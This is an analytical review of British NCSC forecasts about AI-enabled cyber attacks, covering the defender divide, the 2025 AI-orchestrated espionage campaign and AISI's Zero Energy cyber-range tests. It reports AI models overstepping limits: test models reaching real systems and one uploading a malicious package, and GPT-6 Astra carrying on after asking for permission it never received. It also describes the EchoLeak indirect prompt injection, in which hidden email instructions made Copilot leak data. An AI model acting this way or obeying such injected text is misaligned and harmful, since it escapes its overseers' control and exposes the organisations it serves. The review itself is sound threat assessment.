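The NCSC's 2026 annual review repeated the judgement that a gap is almost certain, but this should not count as separate confirmation, since the same organisation made the original forecast. Horne (2024) had already spoken of a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's defences at the launch of the 2024 review. He was comparing defenders with attackers, whereas the 2025 forecast compares defenders with each other. Horne's gap could therefore widen without increasing the digital divide, if all defenders fell behind at the same rate.

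Showing that the divide is widening would require the distribution of patching times on at least two dates. A regular scan of British internet addresses could record how many systems still had a critical flaw seven, 14 and 60 days after a fix was released. If the fastest tenth of owners cut their patching time from five days to one while the slowest tenth stayed at 90, the divide would have widened. Break-in rates for comparable organisations with and without Cyber Essentials certification would also help, although organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful in other ways.

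The government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey comes closest to tracking the divide. It asks businesses and charities of different sizes about their precautions, so it can show whether small firms lag behind large ones. But it relies on what respondents say about their policies, and an organisation with a policy of installing updates within 14 days may not follow it. The new vulnerability centre could provide much better data if the NCSC chose to publish it. There is good reason to think that a divide exists and some reason to think that AI is making it worse, but no public data series yet measures the change directly.

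The government's position shows why the unit of comparison matters, because a single organisation can be ahead in some respects and behind in others. The government has scanned hundreds of repositories with some of the world's best AI models. Yet in late November an attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. Chapman said there were indications that the attackers may have used AI tools. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered a review of the government's cyber defences.

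### Attackers against defenders

The NCSC's recent statements seem inconsistent about which side AI favours. The 2026 review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or operate the network, so they can put sensors in it, change it and define what counts as acceptable behaviour, none of which an intruder can do at first.

Six weeks earlier, Chismon had argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defenders often get no such signal, because when nothing happens, the defence may have worked or there may have been no attack. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a defender's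 mistake, such as a bad firewall rule, can stop a business from trading. Martin reports that Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

The two positions are mostly compatible, because the review describes an advantage that defenders have yet to realise and Chismon describes what they can safely automate today. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) made a similar distinction in June. They wrote that AI would help improve defence "over time" but was already accelerating the threat, and that the timeline for a fundamental change was "not years, it is months".

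The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three defensive tasks: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Chismon's objections apply mainly to automated response. When a model searches source code for flaws, the defender does get a clear signal, because an engineer can safely test a suspected flaw on a copy. Defenders can also search private code that attackers have never seen. The structural advantage looks most real here, and Project Dromos is an example of it.

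Some conflict remains because hardening ends with a change to a live system. Chismon's problem therefore returns when somebody has to install the fix and accept the risk of an outage. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast and organisations install fixes at the old speed, much of the defenders' advantage will go unused. Cyber Shield has the same difficulty. Its initial phase is to detect and block attacks, but Chismon acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. He advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to judge further automation partly by whether they can reverse its effects. On present evidence he is right about the next year or so. Whether the review is right about the longer run depends on how quickly ordinary organisations learn to patch, and their record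 is not encouraging.

### Critical systems and AI systems

The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. The main public figure, from Horne's lecture, is more than 200 infrastructure incidents, about 75% of them linked to states. RUSI gives the period as "the year to May 2026", which some reports have taken to mean the five months from January. Twelve months is more likely, because the NCSC supported only 337 incidents of every kind in the year to August 2026, and 200 infrastructure cases in five months would leave just 137 for everything else.

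If the figures cover twelve months, infrastructure accounts for about three-fifths of the NCSC's caseload, and states were responsible for about 150 incidents. That is a serious threat, but it does not show whether the forecast was right. Without a figure for the previous year, it is unclear whether the number rose, and a rise might mean only that hostile states tried harder. The NCSC says the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which the UK and the EU blamed on Russia's FSB, could have cut power to 500,000 people had it succeeded. The attack shows that a state was willing to target the grid, but it is not evidence that AI had made the grid easier to break into.

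The judgement that AI systems give attackers a new way in was close to certain from the start, since almost any software that an organisation connects to its network adds something to attack. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions for the model, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that indirect prompt injection can work against a widely used product, but it is not evidence of how often criminals succeed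 with it.

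## Fully automated attacks and the NCSC's revised forecast

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027, which means a chance of roughly 30%. It added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Most of the terms in this forecast can be read strictly or loosely, so scoring it requires first deciding which developments would count.

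### What would count

In an end-to-end attack, the attacker researches the target, gets in, moves between machines, takes control of the important ones, and then steals data or does damage, usually while trying not to alert anyone. Software that takes control of a network and stops there has carried out most of an end-to-end attack, but not the final stage.

The NCSC's remark about skilled people suggests that an attack is fully automated if nobody with hacking expertise has to step in between the order and the result, although somebody still has to decide to attack. For example, an attack is fully automated if a criminal enters a company's name and the software steals its customer database without further help. An attack in which a team reviews the software's findings every few hours and tells it where to go next is only partly automated.

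"Advanced" could describe the method or the target. OpenAI has a more precise threshold for rating its own models "Critical" for cyber security. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can meet it either by finding zero-days and writing working exploits for them across hardened systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets. Both would count as advanced, but logging in with a password that someone left on a public website would not.

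The hardest word to interpret is "development". Read literally, it covers a system that never leaves the laboratory. But the NCSC was assessing the threat to the UK, so most readers would expect a hostile state or a criminal group to have the system, and probably to have used it on a real organisation with working defences.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The forecast's first serious test came six months later, in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It described an operation that Anthropic had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number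 of them.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with human operators stepping in for perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from research to a break-in and deciding which data to take.

The percentage is less informative than it looks because it depends on what counts as work. If a model performs 5,000 actions and a person makes five decisions, the model has done 99.9% of the work by number of actions. But if the operation would have failed without those five decisions, they matter far more than their 0.1% share.

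Outside researchers had other doubts. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let other defenders check its account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other critics noted that the group used common open-source tools, and compared the advance to older hacking kits that also automated tedious work. Anthropic itself said Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

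Even if Anthropic's account is right in every detail, the campaign fits the 2025 forecast. Skilled people stayed in the loop and automated parts of the attack, which the NCSC had called almost certain. If the sceptics are right, the campaign fits the forecast even better. But the analysts should have been worried by how few decisions were left for people to make.

### Models that entered real systems

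Martin reported a different kind of case, in which models broke into systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and explained them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

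These cases go further than the espionage campaign in one respect, because no skilled person was directing the models towards those companies. The targets were also real. But the models mostly got in by basic means, so few of the break-ins could count as advanced. The same is true of the agentic tools that criminals began to use that autumn.

The incidents are still a concern for organisations with poor security, because an attack on them doesn't need to be advanced to succeed. The NCSC's forecast called advanced fully automated attacks "unlikely" but gave no probability for simple ones. A reader in 2025 could easily have taken the forecast as reassurance about automated attacks in general.

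### The forecasts to 2028

The NCSC revised its forecast in November 2026, in the 2026 assessment and a matching chapter of its annual review. It had given one forecast to 2028 earlier that year, in Horne's lecture at RUSI. The table compares these forecasts with the closest judgements from May 2025.

| Subject | 2025 forecast, to 2027 | 2026 forecasts, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Fully automated advanced attacks *unlikely*; skilled people stay in the loop | People *highly likely* still needed to direct and check the work |
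| Attackers' efficiency | Elements of intrusion *almost certainly* more effective and efficient | Speed, scale and efficiency *highly likely* to increase |
| Use by states | Only highly capable states get the full benefit in advanced operations (no likelihood term) | China, Russia and others *highly likely* to use AI routinely for geopolitical goals |
| Critical infrastructure | *Realistic possibility* that critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag | AI-powered malware *highly likely* in a ransomware attack |
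| Known vulnerabilities | AI *almost certainly* makes attackers better at exploiting them | Attackers *likely* to exploit them at scale in legacy technology |

The NCSC's two forecasts about human involvement are probably about different things. In 2025 it judged a fully automated advanced attack "unlikely", which left a 65% to 75% chance that nobody would develop one. It now considers it "highly likely", meaning 80% to 90%, that attackers will generally need people, and this forecast covers an extra year of progress. If the two forecasts were about the same thing, the NCSC would have become more confident that people will remain necessary, which would be strange after the events of 2026. A single working example would refute the 2025 judgement, but the new one could still be correct despite several exceptions, which would justify its higher probability.

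Even if people are needed to direct and check the work, they may not control it. Socket reports that in independent evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without receiving it.

The wording on efficiency moved the other way, from "almost certainly" to "highly likely". The newer phrase comes from the summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the annual review chapter, which also says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. The NCSC is very unlikely to have had less evidence of efficiency gains in 2026 than in 2025, but its new judgement covers the speed and scale of whole operations, while the old one required only "elements" of an intrusion to improve.

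The forecasts about states are more specific than those in the 2025 assessment, which did not name any country. The annual review, as Constantin reports, names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and says it is highly likely to intend to do so. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether "routinely" has proved accurate, since states rarely admit to their operations and the use of a model leaves little evidence.

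The ransomware forecast at least describes an event. But "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that uses an AI model while it runs, which would be fairly new, or one that a criminal wrote with a model's help. The forecast is a real prediction if it has the first meaning. But in May 2025 the NCSC already thought attackers were almost certainly using AI to generate basic malware. Under the second meaning, a single attack with such malware on a hospital or a water company would make the forecast true, so 80% to 90% looks too low.

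The revised forecast's deadline is as unclear as that of the 2025 forecast. Read strictly, "by 2028" means by the end of 2027, about 14 months after publication. The headline of the NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* instead has "within two years", which runs to November 2028. The headline also replaces "highly likely" with an unqualified claim that the UK is "facing" such attacks, much as the NCSC's publicity overstated the analysts' wording in 2025.

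### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, four weeks after the annual review, AISI published the strongest evidence so far against the 2025 judgement. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range.

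Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. The company's corporate, management and research systems sit in separate "forests", Microsoft's term for self-contained sets of accounts and computers. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs software that looks for malicious activity.

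The builders of the Zero Energy range spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike the designers of earlier ranges, they did not plant a weak path for the model to find. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave them the single objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems, with no advice on how to do it.

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
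|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

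The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It makes the attack more advanced than the summer's break-ins, which used exposed credentials. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. But AISI used the same network every time, so the runs provide only one data point about company networks in general.

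Tests on a wider range of tasks also show a large advance, but a less complete one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any labelled "Elite", the top category. The labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Still, GPT-6 Astra failed most of the hard challenges, despite its perfect record on Zero Energy.

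### How far the result carries over to real networks

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test did not measure what a member of the public could do with the models. A criminal using GPT-6.2 Astra would first have to get around OpenAI's safeguards, which the NCSC expected skilled criminals to attempt.

Several features of the range also made the task easier. A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off because they did not work well in the simulation. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the software lacked fixes issued since the start of September. Many real companies take longer than that to install fixes, but a company that followed the NCSC's advice would not.

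The most important limit is that no security team or AI system was watching for alerts, investigating them or removing the intruder, although automated protection was running on the machines. AISI says the results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. This gap in the evidence is large for a bank with staff on duty all night, but much smaller for a firm whose IT department leaves at six on Friday. An attack that started then and took the median time would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning.

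Some differences make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. It was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most businesses, and those differences could help either attackers or defenders. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. That is right about the models' ability on this range, but they might do worse against a company that actively defends itself.

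### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded the same day with Haigh's blog post. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but warned against taking it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, and said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date. The NCSC's own forecast also dates from 2025, although the NCSC was not referring to it.

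The NCSC also wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks, especially those that do not meet standards such as Cyber Essentials. The probability yardstick includes "likely" but not "possible", and the NCSC qualified "likely" with "perhaps". It also did not specify the proportion, which could be 2% or 40%. This is the NCSC's most direct statement on the question, but nobody will be able to check whether the forecast was right. The vagueness may be excusable because the statement appeared in a blog post rather than a formal assessment.

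The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, so it asked organisations whether they could spot suspicious activity on their internet-facing systems, then isolate and recover those systems. It advised them to replace or remove any system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to treat it as possibly compromised until then. This advice is sensible, but it will help least where nobody is available to respond to an alert.

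### Whether the 2025 judgement has failed

None of the three main cases meets every condition in the strict reading of the forecast.

| Case | No skilled person steering | Advanced method | Real target | Went on to theft or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes, in a few cases |
| Models in security tests, summer 2026 | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |
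| Zero Energy, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

On this evidence, the judgement still holds as a forecast about real attacks, but the evidence is not very strong. An attacker who had fully automated an attack would have no reason to announce it, and investigators would struggle to prove that no skilled person was involved.

The judgement has mostly failed as a statement about what AI can do. The NCSC based it on the need for skilled people to stay involved, but on Zero Energy a model worked on a hard problem for a median of 15 hours without them. An intruder who controls the research systems can usually copy the research, so the missing last stage is probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacle might be carrying out the attack while a competent security team is watching. AISI could test this by repeating the exercise with defenders on duty. If the success rate were high, almost the only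 remaining support for the judgement would be that no known attacker had yet carried out a fully automated attack.

The final score will depend on the deadline. If the period ends with 2026, the forecast about real attacks will probably hold, since only a few weeks remain. It is much more likely to fail if the deadline is December 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. AISI's estimate of a four-to-six-month lag would put that at roughly March to May, leaving attackers at least seven months to use such a model without having to get past a company's safeguards. The chance of a fully automated advanced attack on a real organisation by December 2027 now looks well above 30%.
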